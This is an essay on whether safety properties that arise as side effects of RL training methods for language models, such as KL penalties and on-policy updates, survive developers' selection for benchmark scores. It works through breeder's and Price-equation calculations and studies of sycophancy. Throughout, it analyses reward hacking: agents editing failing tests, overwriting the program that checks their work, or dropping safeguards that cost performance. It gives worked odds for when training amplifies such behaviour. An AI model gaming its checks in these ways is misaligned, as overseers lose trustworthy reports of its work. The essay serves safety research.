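# Why incidental safety benefits of training algorithms may not survive selection for capability

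## What an incidental safety benefit is

An incidental safety benefit is a property that makes an AI system safer but comes from a training method developers chose for another reason. For example, developers may adopt a method because it keeps training stable or lets the model learn more from each example, and the resulting models may also be easier to predict or correct. Because developers weren't aiming for that effect, they may not notice if the next method lacks it. They change methods often and judge the changes mostly by scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do.

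The clearest cases come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. These models first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of mostly human writing. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, describes a fully open example called Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers first had the model imitate about a million worked answers, then trained it on about a million pairs of better and worse replies, and finally on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. A training run's recipe is the full set of choices that defines it (algorithm, loss terms, data, environments and settings).

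### One prompt, one update

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 24?" The model assigns a probability to every possible reply. This makes it a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs given an input, usually written π(y|x) for reply y and prompt x. In reinforcement learning (RL), the training system draws a few replies from this distribution, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Suppose it draws four replies, and one of them gives the right answer, 408.

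The score is the reward. For arithmetic, a program compares each reply with an answer key and assigns 1 or 0; for code, it can run unit tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A request for advice on nerves before a speech has no answer key, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They show people pairs of replies, record which reply each person prefers, and fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. The standard method models the probability that a person prefers the first reply as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent; if the first is higher by 2, it is 88 percent. The reward model approximates human judgement, and it can be badly wrong about replies unlike the ones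 people compared.

Back to the four replies, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the right reply is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. These differences are called advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses exactly this comparison within a group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. The update changes the model's parameters θ according to

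$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where A is the advantage and the second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes reply y more likely. The right reply gains probability and the wrong ones lose it.

Since all four replies came from the current model, this is on-policy training. Imitating a fixed set of answers, or another model's answers, is off-policy and pulls the model towards text it might almost never produce itself. On-policy training can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally, and Lambert reports evidence that this alone tends to keep a model close to where it started.

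### How far a model may move

The advantages show which way to move, but they describe the old policy, and they become a poor guide once the new policy behaves very differently. To limit the movement one needs a measure of it, and the usual measure is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If Q splits its probability 50–50 between two replies and P splits it 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51 nats, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners talk as if it were.

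Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used it to prove a guarantee. They estimated how well a new policy would do from situations that the old policy had visited, and showed that the true performance η is at least this estimate L minus a multiple of the divergence:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

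Here ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and the divergence is the largest in any situation. If every update maximises the right-hand side, performance never falls. But with γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, so following the formula exactly allows only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a cap on the average divergence per update, which allows larger steps. The set of policies within the cap is the trust region. They tested the method, known as TRPO, on simulated robots that swim, hop and walk, and on Atari games. They say they wanted reliable improvement with little tuning, and they loosened their limit when it slowed learning.

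Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) achieves a similar result more simply. It tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and clips the objective so that it becomes flat once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the advantage favours. If the model gave the right reply a probability of 0.10 before the update, raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. (Most implementations apply this to each token, or piece of text, separately.) *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) again gives a practical reason, which is that the update becomes far too large without a constraint. GRPO uses the same clipping. Research on such limits continues, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the 2015 guarantee for RLVR, again measuring distance from the policy before the update.

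A KL penalty works from a different starting point. It subtracts from the reward a multiple β of the policy's divergence from a reference model, which is a frozen earlier model, usually the one that existed just before RL began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The trust region moves with the policy, so small updates can add up to a large change over a long run. Suppose each update raises the probability of some reply by 20 percent, the edge of PPO's band. A reply that starts at 1 percent then passes 95 percent after 25 updates. A KL penalty, by contrast, depends on the policy's total distance from the fixed reference model, however small the steps.

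### The argument that safety comes free

In 2025, someone argued in an online discussion of AI safety that this technical history was good news. The argument was that researchers who cared only about performance kept converging on the same design, which shifts probability from bad actions to good ones and disturbs the rest of the distribution as little as possible. The evidence was the main RL objectives, taken in order of publication. REINFORCE, from 1992, scales each update by the reward and has no limit beyond the step size. Actor-critic methods compare the reward with the one expected in that situation. The natural policy gradient of 2001 measures a step by how much it changes the model's behaviour, whereas earlier methods measured the change in its parameters. TRPO, PPO, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, discussed below) and GRPO followed.

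An older thought experiment connects this to safety. An "outcome pump" is an imaginary device that makes a specified outcome more probable by any available means. Its owner sees his mother trapped in a burning building and asks for her to be out of it. The gas main explodes and the blast throws her body clear, which meets the request as stated. An optimiser that searches all possible means for the highest score has the same defect. In machine learning, it commonly appears as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

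A policy that changes in small steps from familiar behaviour looks much less like an outcome pump. Training reinforces carrying people out through the door, because the model sometimes does that, and never reinforces the explosion, because the model never does it. The argument is that this makes bizarre solutions less likely, not impossible. Even so, if it is right, capability research has been producing an important safety property as a side effect. The worry is whether that trend will hold and what a break in it would look like.

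For the KL penalty one can work out how much protection there is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result about the policy that maximises the penalised objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each reply's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model favours an ordinary plan over a bizarre one by 1,000 to 1. If both get the same reward, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. The bizarre plan becomes more likely than the ordinary one only if its reward is higher by more than β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk on this subject, mentions an open-source training library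 that sets β to 0.05, which makes the threshold about 0.35. The penalty therefore keeps the ordinary plan more likely when both plans do equally well. But if rewards range from 0 to 1 and only the bizarre plan gets the full reward of 1 while the ordinary plan gets 0, the difference exceeds the threshold and the bizarre plan becomes more likely. If β is zero, any difference in reward is enough.

The argument is weaker for limits on update size. RL on robots and games traditionally starts from a random policy, so small updates don't keep the policy close to sensible behaviour. One of the argument's premises is that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre solutions, yet TRPO and PPO, which limit update size, appeared in those same years. Small updates therefore cannot explain the apparent improvement on their own. They need a starting model that already behaves in ordinary ways,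 and language models learn such behaviour from human text. The argument allowed for this by listing scale and imitation of humans as rival explanations.

All these methods also measure change in the probability of actions, which for a language model means text, rather than outcomes. A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass, for example, can repair the program or edit the test. Both produce fluent, unremarkable code, and the reference model might favour the honest repair by only 20 to 1. At β = 0.05, a reward lead of 0.15 for editing the test then tips the balance towards cheating. A KL penalty is good at preventing gibberish but much worse at preventing a bad plan written in normal prose. In the 2025 argument, the ideal is a small change in the distribution over outcomes, and existing methods are a step towards it. Calling them a step seems too generous when the harmful option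 is already common in the reference model.

One technical detail in the argument is simply wrong. It says that DPO limits change relative to the policy just before each update. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues get there by turning the formula above around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Only the difference between two rewards matters for a preference, so Z cancels, and what remains is a loss that one can compute from the two models' probabilities:

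$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected one, and both probabilities in h are for the same prompt. The anchor is π_ref, which Rafailov and colleagues identify as the initial supervised model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise locates the implicit KL constraint in the reference model. Lambert's textbook adds a practical detail that settles the matter: developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and reuse them throughout. An anchor that moved at every update would make this impossible.

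With that corrected, the single trend splits into two.

| Method | Year | What limits the change | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1992 | Step size only | No anchor |
| Natural policy gradient | 2001 | Step size in terms of behaviour | Current policy |
| TRPO | 2015 | Cap on average KL divergence | Policy before the update |
| PPO | 2017 | Clipped probability ratio | Policy before the update |
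| DPO | 2023 | Implicit KL penalty | Fixed reference model |
| GRPO | 2024 | Clipped ratio and KL penalty | Policy before the update; reference model |

Developers can drop one limit and keep the other, and Lambert notes that many recent recipes have dropped the KL penalty. These recipes still use clipping or something like it, so anyone who treats "small policy changes" as one property will miss the change.

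### Incidental and intended benefits

A safety benefit is incidental, whatever its size, if developers adopted the method that produces it for some other reason. When a company trains a model on human judgements of which reply is less harmful, the resulting caution is an intended benefit. The developers wanted it, probably have a test for it, and will be unhappy if the next model fails that test.

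The KL penalty is a less clear example. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard reasons for it: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, preserves variety in the replies, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Lambert describes what over-optimised models produce, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters. These are problems of quality. The first reason is close to a safety concern, since exploiting an inaccurate reward model is a form of reward hacking, but a developer who acts on it wants good answers. If an answer key replaces the reward model, most of that reason disappears, because the key marks a correct answer as right however far the policy has moved from its starting point. The safety interest in unsurprising behaviour remains just as strong, but the developer now has less reason to keep the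 penalty, which makes the incidental benefit vulnerable.

An incidental benefit can become an intended one. This happens, for example, when a KL penalty has stopped helping the scores but a developer keeps it because it makes the model's behaviour easier to anticipate.

### Two levels of selection

Selection for capability means keeping whatever scores best on task performance, and it happens both within and between training runs. Within a run, thousands of updates make replies with above-average reward more likely, which changes the model's behaviour. Between runs, developers compare finished models on benchmarks and use the better training recipe for the next run, which changes the algorithm, the data or a setting such as β.

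A safety benefit can be lost when developers change the training recipe or when the policy changes during a run, and either can happen without the other. Developers who use a KL penalty today usually set β to a small constant, so a policy trained at 0.05 is penalized for diverging from the reference model until the run ends. (The first work to apply RLHF to language models varied β during training, as Lambert recounts, but the aim was to keep the divergence near a target.) However, a developer who tries 0.05, 0.01 and 0 and keeps the setting that scores best can remove the penalty without considering safety. Conversely, if editing the tests earns reward, that habit can spread during a run even though the recipe is unchanged and no developer decided to allow it. A benefit therefore has to survive both kinds of change, and evidence that it survives one is weak evidence that it survives the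 other.

Training recipes change quickly. In his lecture, Lambert calls most regularisation methods other than the KL penalty "scaffolding", meaning that developers add them to stabilise one set-up and remove them when simplifying the recipe for the next generation of models. If one of those methods also made models safer, people had about one generation to notice the benefit.

Judging whether a particular benefit will last comes down to five questions, best taken in this order:

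1. What produces the benefit? The 2025 argument credits small policy changes in general, but the cases above point to an ordinary starting model together with a fixed anchor. With the wrong cause in mind, one watches the wrong part of the recipe.
2. What selects for it? The reward may favour the property, or the benchmarks may, or both, or neither.
3. What does it cost? A property that lowers scores gives developers a reason to remove it, even if they have nothing against it.
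4. Is it tied to capability? There is a structural tie when removing the safety property would also cost capability and no cheap substitute is available. Claims that a method is needed for stability or for efficient learning belong here, and the words "no cheap substitute" are usually the hard part to establish.
5. Does it persist when somebody measures it? The first four answers support a prediction. Testing that prediction takes a comparison of the same safety behaviour before and after further training for capability.

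## Finding out whether anything selects for the benefit

The argument against relying on an incidental safety benefit is that selection, which works through reward within a run and benchmarks between runs, ignores any safety property that neither measures. The property can still change because it is correlated with something that is measured, because it has a drawback, or by chance. If it gets worse, no score falls, so nobody has a reason to repair it. How long it lasts therefore depends on the reward, the data and the competing training recipes, all of which may be different next year.

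A safety benefit that nothing selects for may disappear, but it can also survive for years or even improve. Predicting the outcome requires knowing whether selection for capability strengthens or weakens the benefit, and by how much. Biologists worked out how to calculate this kind of effect decades ago.

### Selection on several traits at once

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, some of his foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer recount in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). This is called a correlated response, in which an unselected property changes because it varies together with a selected one.

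The standard formula for such cases is the breeder's equation for several traits, which goes back to Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*:

$$\Delta \bar z = G\,b, \qquad b = P^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, z).$$

Here z is a list of traits and w is relative fitness, an individual's success in surviving or reproducing divided by the average. P holds the variances and covariances of the traits as measured, and G holds the part of them that offspring inherit. Each entry of b is the effect of one trait on fitness when the others stay the same. (Biologists write β for b, but β is already the strength of the KL penalty.) Take two traits, capability and safety, and suppose safety has no effect of its own on fitness. The equation then reduces to

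$$\Delta \bar z_{\text{safety}} = G_{\text{safety, capability}} \; b_{\text{capability}}.$$

Selection for capability changes safety in proportion to the strength of that selection and to the inherited covariance between safety and capability. If the covariance is zero, the selection does not change safety.

The indirect effect can outweigh a direct one. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) describes 94 bugs that washed up on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. With the other measurements held equal, bugs with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive, a direct effect of +0.58 in standardised units. Yet the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the sample as a whole. Selection strongly favoured small wings (−0.74), and thorax size and wing size were correlated at 0.71, so selection on wings shifted average thorax size by −0.74 × 0.71, or about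 −0.53. Selection on two other body parts shifted it by another −0.12. Adding the direct effect gives a total of −0.07, which matches the measured −0.06 apart from rounding. A safety property could decline in the same way even though it improves a model's scores when other properties are held equal.

Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that measuring a trait's covariance with fitness gives the total change in a single analysis, but does not separate direct selection from selection on correlated traits. The breeder's equation, they note, separates the two, but only for traits that have been measured. For an incidental safety benefit, the total shows the direction of change under the current training recipe, and the breakdown helps to judge whether a different recipe would change that direction.

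### What reward does to the share of safe replies

For a KL-penalised training run there is an exact version of this calculation, at least for the ideal policy that the objective defines. Give each reply a value s, which is 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it isn't. Since that policy reweights the reference model's replies by e^(r/β), the share of safe replies after training is E[s e^(r/β)] / E[e^(r/β)], where both averages run over the reference model's replies. Subtracting the original share, E[s], leaves a covariance:

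$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(s,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded property of a reply. Their formula looks slightly different because their β is the inverse of the penalty strength. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) contains the same identity for a related problem, in which one reward steers the model and another measures the result.

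Suppose the reference model succeeds on 20 percent of its attempts at some task. Of the successes 70 percent are safe, and of the failures 95 percent, so 90 percent of all attempts are safe. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. At β = 1 the successes have weight e, or 2.72, and the failures have weight 1. The average weight is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 = 1.34, which lifts the successes to 40 percent of all attempts. The safe share is then 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.95, or 85 percent. With a weaker penalty the shift is larger:

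| Penalty strength β | Attempts that succeed | Attempts that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% |
| 10 | 22% | 90% |
| 1 | 40% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 79% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 70% |

The reward in this example has no safety term, but safety still falls because unsafe attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and safe ones only 16 percent. If successful and failed attempts were equally likely to be safe, the covariance would be zero and the safe share would stay at 90 percent for every β in the table. Theoretical claims that RLVR preserves safety rely on a condition like this.

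The decline stops at 70 percent because the reward only separates successes from failures, so reweighting cannot make the model less safe than its successes already were. The penalty does little to prevent the decline. At β = 0.1, moving to near-certain success produces a divergence of 1.6 nats and so a penalty of 0.16, while the average reward rises by 0.8.

A developer could estimate this covariance before training by sampling attempts from the reference model and comparing the safety of successes and failures. One mistake would be to pool attempts across prompts. The identity holds for each prompt separately, because training compares replies to the same prompt. Suppose the model succeeds 90 percent of the time and is safe 99 percent of the time on an easy prompt, and succeeds 10 percent of the time and is safe 80 percent of the time on a hard one, with safety unrelated to success on both.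 Under the identity, training on these prompts would not change safety. But if the developer pooled equal numbers of attempts from each, successes would be 97 percent safe and failures 82 percent, which would look like strong selection for safety.

The other mistake is to assume that strong training pushes in the same direction as weak training. When training is weak, the change in the safe share is roughly Cov(s, r)/β, so its sign depends on whether safe replies get higher rewards on average. Under stronger optimisation, rare replies with very high rewards dominate, and Shapira and colleagues show that the sign can flip. Suppose 90 percent of replies are safe and each gets a reward of 0.5, while a tenth of the unsafe replies get 1 and the rest get 0. Safe replies then average 0.5 and unsafe ones 0.1, and at β = 1 the safe share rises to 93 percent. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger,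 it drops to 38 percent. A short pilot run could therefore show a benefit growing when the full run would mostly destroy it.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. This figure describes the reward models and isn't an estimate of how often training makes a model worse, because the replies came from a model instructed to agree or to correct. The researchers then drew several replies from an ordinary assistant model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number drawn, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward models favoured agreement and fell on the others.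 The direction of the change matters more here than the percentage, because comparing the rewards beforehand predicted it.

### The Price equation

The identity above is a special case of an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive it for language models. Let ω be a reply's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

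$$\Delta \bar s = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance is the effect of selection, which raises average safety if the update makes safe replies more likely. The second term, which biologists call transmission, is the effect of changes in an individual's own trait value. For a property of the text it is zero, because the same reply always has the same value. It can matter for properties inside the network, where a concept may move to a different pattern of activity during training. Setting ω = e^(r/β)/E[e^(r/β)] and Δs = 0 gives the identity for the KL penalty.

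The Price equation holds for any update, so a close match between it and a training run is expected. Measuring ω before and after each update already measures the effect of training. Soubki and colleagues therefore call the equation a form of accounting and do not claim that it forecasts a run. Their experiments add evidence about how unrewarded properties behave in practice.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, but kept the problems and the reward rule the same. When the suggestion was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When it was right 10 or 25 percent of the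 time, or when there was no suggestion, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the answers at the end of training. Someone who saw only the runs with poor suggestions could easily conclude that rewarding correct answers produces independent judgement, and would lose that benefit as soon as the training data contained better suggestions.

A second experiment looked at properties with no clear link to reward. Soubki and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to a model with two billion parameters. They picked five features that were more active in correct answers to school mathematics problems, five that were less active, and five whose activity had almost no correlation with correctness. Over 20 updates of GRPO, the positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally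 fell, with both levelling off after about three to five updates. The uncorrelated features fluctuated but stayed near their starting levels. This supports the zero-covariance case, but the run was very short, and the lower layers of the network were frozen so that the features themselves could not change.

### Choosing between recipes

Selection between runs allows a similar calculation. Suppose a company tries 100 recipes and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If capability and safety have a correlation of −0.3 across the recipes, the winner's expected safety is about 0.75 standard deviations (0.3 × 2.5) below the mean. Individual results vary widely, and the winner would still be safer than the typical candidate roughly one time in five. If the correlation is zero, the winner's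 expected safety is the same as that of a recipe picked at random.

Even with zero correlation, safety can drift, because random draws add up. If the company repeats the exercise for each new generation of models, with candidates that vary around the last winner as widely as before, 16 rounds of pure chance typically leave safety about 4 standard deviations from where it began, in either direction. A correlation of −0.1 produces an expected decline of 4 standard deviations over the same period. The typical drift from chance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the expected change from a correlation grows in direct proportion to it, so in the long run even a weak correlation matters more than luck.

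These figures are in standard deviations, which may be small. If all 100 candidates are between 96 and 97 percent safe, a loss of 0.75 standard deviations is a small fraction of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that the next generation inherits the winner's properties. It may not, which is why the breeder's equation keeps G and P separate. The winner's safety may come from a loss term that the next recipe copies, or from a random seed that nobody will reuse.

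In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained several copies of the same model, changing only the random seed. The copies did almost equally well on the standard test but differed noticeably on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. They called this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure and the test score together do not determine how the model behaves elsewhere. Their models were mostly image classifiers and medical predictors, all small by today's standards. The uncorrelated features in the GRPO experiment changed much less, but those runs were short and began from the same pretrained model. When developers also replace the pretrained model, as they do with each major generation, properties outside the benchmarks have more room to change.

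### Drift, correlated response and active loss

A safety property that isn't selected for can decline in several ways, which call for different remedies. Drift is change from chance or side effects, with no selection for or against the property. In a correlated response, selection for capability changes the property in a consistent direction because the two are linked. Active loss happens when the property itself lowers the score, so that b is negative for safety. Repeated runs help to identify drift, which should change the property in different directions across similar runs, whereas the other two change it in the same direction. If breaking the link with capability stops the decline, as changing the accuracy of the suggestions did in the arithmetic experiment, the cause was a correlated response. Under active loss, removing the property should raise the score even if everything else stays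 the same.

Drift often makes useful properties worse. Many of them depend on several settings all being right, and when they are, almost any random change does harm. If safety falls by k/2 times the square of each setting's distance from its best value, then random changes of variance σ² in n settings lower it on average by nkσ²/2. The loss grows with the number of settings, and no gains offset it, because a property at its maximum can't improve. A crude property in the middle of its range is as likely to get better as worse.

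Biologists speak of relaxed selection when an environment stops penalising the loss of a trait. Humans carry a broken version of the gene that lets most mammals make their own vitamin C, probably because our distant ancestors ate so much fruit that the first individuals with the defect were no worse off. The ability could disappear without any advantage in losing it, because mutations kept occurring and nothing removed them. In machine learning, a well-calibrated model is one whose answers are right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence, and likewise for other confidence levels. There are far more ways to be miscalibrated, so if a new training recipe stops rewarding accurate confidence, I would expect calibration to decline even where overconfidence is not rewarded.

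In cave fish, which have lost their eyes, a second cause is plausible. Eyes and the brain tissue behind them use energy, so a fish in the dark does better without them. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell generalised this argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several things that all draw on limited resources, and an AI system optimises an objective that includes only some of them. Under fairly broad conditions, the system pushes everything left out of the objective down to its minimum, because the resources those things use would do more for the objective elsewhere.

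For language models, the limited resource may be computing time, reply length or user attention. Suppose a coding agent can write 1,000 tokens per task and uses 100 of them to list its assumptions, which helps a person catch mistakes. If using those 100 tokens on the solution would raise the success rate even slightly, training favours dropping the list. This pressure is stronger than drift and applies to any safeguard that takes up time or blocks useful actions, such as a gate that checks each action before it runs. It doesn't apply to a property that uses no resources that would help meet the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also assumes that the optimiser can shift resources freely, but a real training run may never find a way to move them from the safeguard to the task.

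### Whether gradient descent selects at all

Some alignment researchers distrust arguments from what selection would favour, because these are of little use unless we also know what variation is available. A wolf with a rifle would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, but no wolf will ever evolve one, because no series of mutations leads there. On-policy training has the same limit. If a game contains a glitch worth a million points that takes 300 exact moves to trigger, an ordinary training run will never discover it, however strongly the reward "selects for" using it. A related objection is that any record of rewards fits many different properties equally well. A model trained on human approval has equally been trained on approval up to some date next year, and the reward alone gives no reason to pick one description over the other.

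I think these points are right, and they weaken confident predictions that training will produce some particular new motive. The argument about incidental benefits requires only variation that already exists and can be measured. If 70 percent of a model's successes are safe and 95 percent of its failures are, then the model already behaves both safely and unsafely, and training can shift it from one to the other. Reweighting can't raise the probability of a behaviour that starts at zero. Soubki and colleagues found the same in a small simulated policy, where a trait that correlates with reward could not become more common if no available action had it. The argument is therefore strong for common behaviours such as editing a test, but weak for elaborate schemes that no model has yet tried.

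A more technical version of the objection is that natural selection acts on a population, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of parameters. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that this difference is smaller than it looks. He writes an update as

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi,$$

where f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, M rescales the step, b covers influences such as momentum (unlike the b in the breeder's equation) and ξ is noise. In natural selection M is the covariance matrix of the traits. As the population narrows towards a single point, the regressions in the Price equation become gradients, and the same form describes an update to one model. Frank is clear that this is a way of writing down change and not a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. So it answers the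 complaint that the equations cannot apply, but leaves open how fast any given property will move.

On speed the details do matter. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) compares gradient ascent with the replicator equation, the usual model of evolution in which each type grows according to its advantage over the average. In a mixture of strategies with weights w, ordinary gradient ascent changes the score behind each weight at a rate

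$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R),$$

where r_i is the strategy's reward and R̄ is the average. The replicator equation lacks the leading factor w_i, and to recover it one has to use the natural gradient, as the policy-gradient method of 2001 did. At a weight of one in a thousand, a rare strategy's score therefore rises a thousand times more slowly than it would under replicator dynamics. Harmful behaviour that is rare in the reference model gets some protection from this, and further protection from the fact that training may never sample it. The protection weakens as the behaviour becomes common.

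Real updates also change the probability of replies other than the one reinforced, including replies to prompts that never appear in training, because all replies share the same parameters. The exact formula for the KL optimum ignores this, and Shapira and colleagues list the omission among their idealisations. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, deal with the problem by applying selection to causes of behaviour. In their 2025 behavioural selection model, patterns of computation inside a network compete for influence over what it does, and a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. Two patterns that cause identical behaviour in training gain equally, so which one ends up controlling the network depends on how common or easy to learn each was beforehand. For example, a model may leave tests unaltered because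 it tries to do what the user wants, or because it expects someone to check. While checks are reliable, neither reward nor a covariance measured on training tasks can distinguish these two causes.

Selection between recipes is also much weaker than selection within a training run. Picking one recipe out of 100 conveys at most 6.6 bits of information, since that is enough to specify the winner. A few such choices can shift a property that already varies, as in the example with a correlation of −0.3, but they cannot build anything intricate. A training run can do much more because it makes thousands of updates, each based on many scored replies. A few generations of bad luck are therefore the main danger to a benefit that depends on which recipe won, while a single run may be enough to remove a benefit that the reward itself works against.

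### Engineers who look ahead

The comparison with breeding bugs and foxes may be misleading, because the people who design training recipes can plan, unlike evolution. They read papers, guess which changes will help, and can keep something they value even when it lowers a benchmark score by a point.

The conclusion changes for benefits that developers measure and protect, since these have become intended. The argument applies only when developers choose training algorithms by benchmark scores alone. Habit also helps preserve incidental benefits, because teams tend to copy a training recipe that works and alter a few parts, which carries over many properties that nobody has examined.

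Engineers who anticipate what will improve scores can speed up the loss of properties that don't. A mutation that removes a useless organ may take thousands of generations to spread, while an engineer can delete a component the same day they decide it is useless. Engineers deliberately remove the temporary stabilisers that Lambert calls scaffolding, usually for good technical reasons but without considering the effect on safety.

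The 100 candidate recipes are not a random sample of possible ones, because people chose them expecting higher scores. Safety and capability might be unrelated across all possible recipes even if the ideas currently in fashion (longer runs, weaker penalties, rewards from automatic checkers) all push safety in the same direction. The calculation should therefore use the correlation among the recipes a company is actually considering, which can only be measured by running a safety test on the losing candidates as well as the winner.

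## Checking what developers do when the benefit costs performance: the KL penalty

The KL penalty is a rare observable case of selection between training recipes. It sometimes lowers scores, and its coefficient, β, shows whether a developer kept it. Developers of open models often publish β, or at least the loss function, so their choices since 2019 show what happens to an incidental benefit when it hurts performance. How much they lost by dropping the penalty depends on how much protection it provided.

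### What the penalty guarantees

The formula given earlier for the optimal policy, π* ∝ π_ref e^(r/β), has a short proof. Turned around, as in DPO, it expresses the reward as r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. If one substitutes this for the reward in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

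The term β log Z does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*. Lambert gives the same derivation in his lecture and calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

Replies with equal rewards keep their original odds, as in the earlier example of the ordinary and the bizarre plan. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), which applies methods from statistical physics to language-model agents, works out what happens as β shrinks towards zero. The optimal policy ends up choosing only among the replies with the highest reward, but within that group it still follows the reference model's proportions. So even a tiny penalty favours the ordinary method when an ordinary and a bizarre one work equally well. At exactly zero the objective is indifferent between them, and the choice depends on the optimiser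 and on chance. (This concerns the ideal solution. A real run may end long before such a weak preference has any visible effect.)

The same derivation shows that β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so *Potential emergence in LLM agents* uses the ratio between rewards and β. A β of 0.05 restrains training much less when rewards run from 0 to 10 than when they run from 0 to 1.

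### An action with odds of one in a million

Suppose the reference model completes a task in some odd way, such as overwriting the program that checks its work, once in a million attempts. Suppose also that this action earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of this action by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which raises the action to 2 percent of attempts. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, and the action occurs in almost every attempt. The last column below gives the results for an action that starts at one in a thousand.

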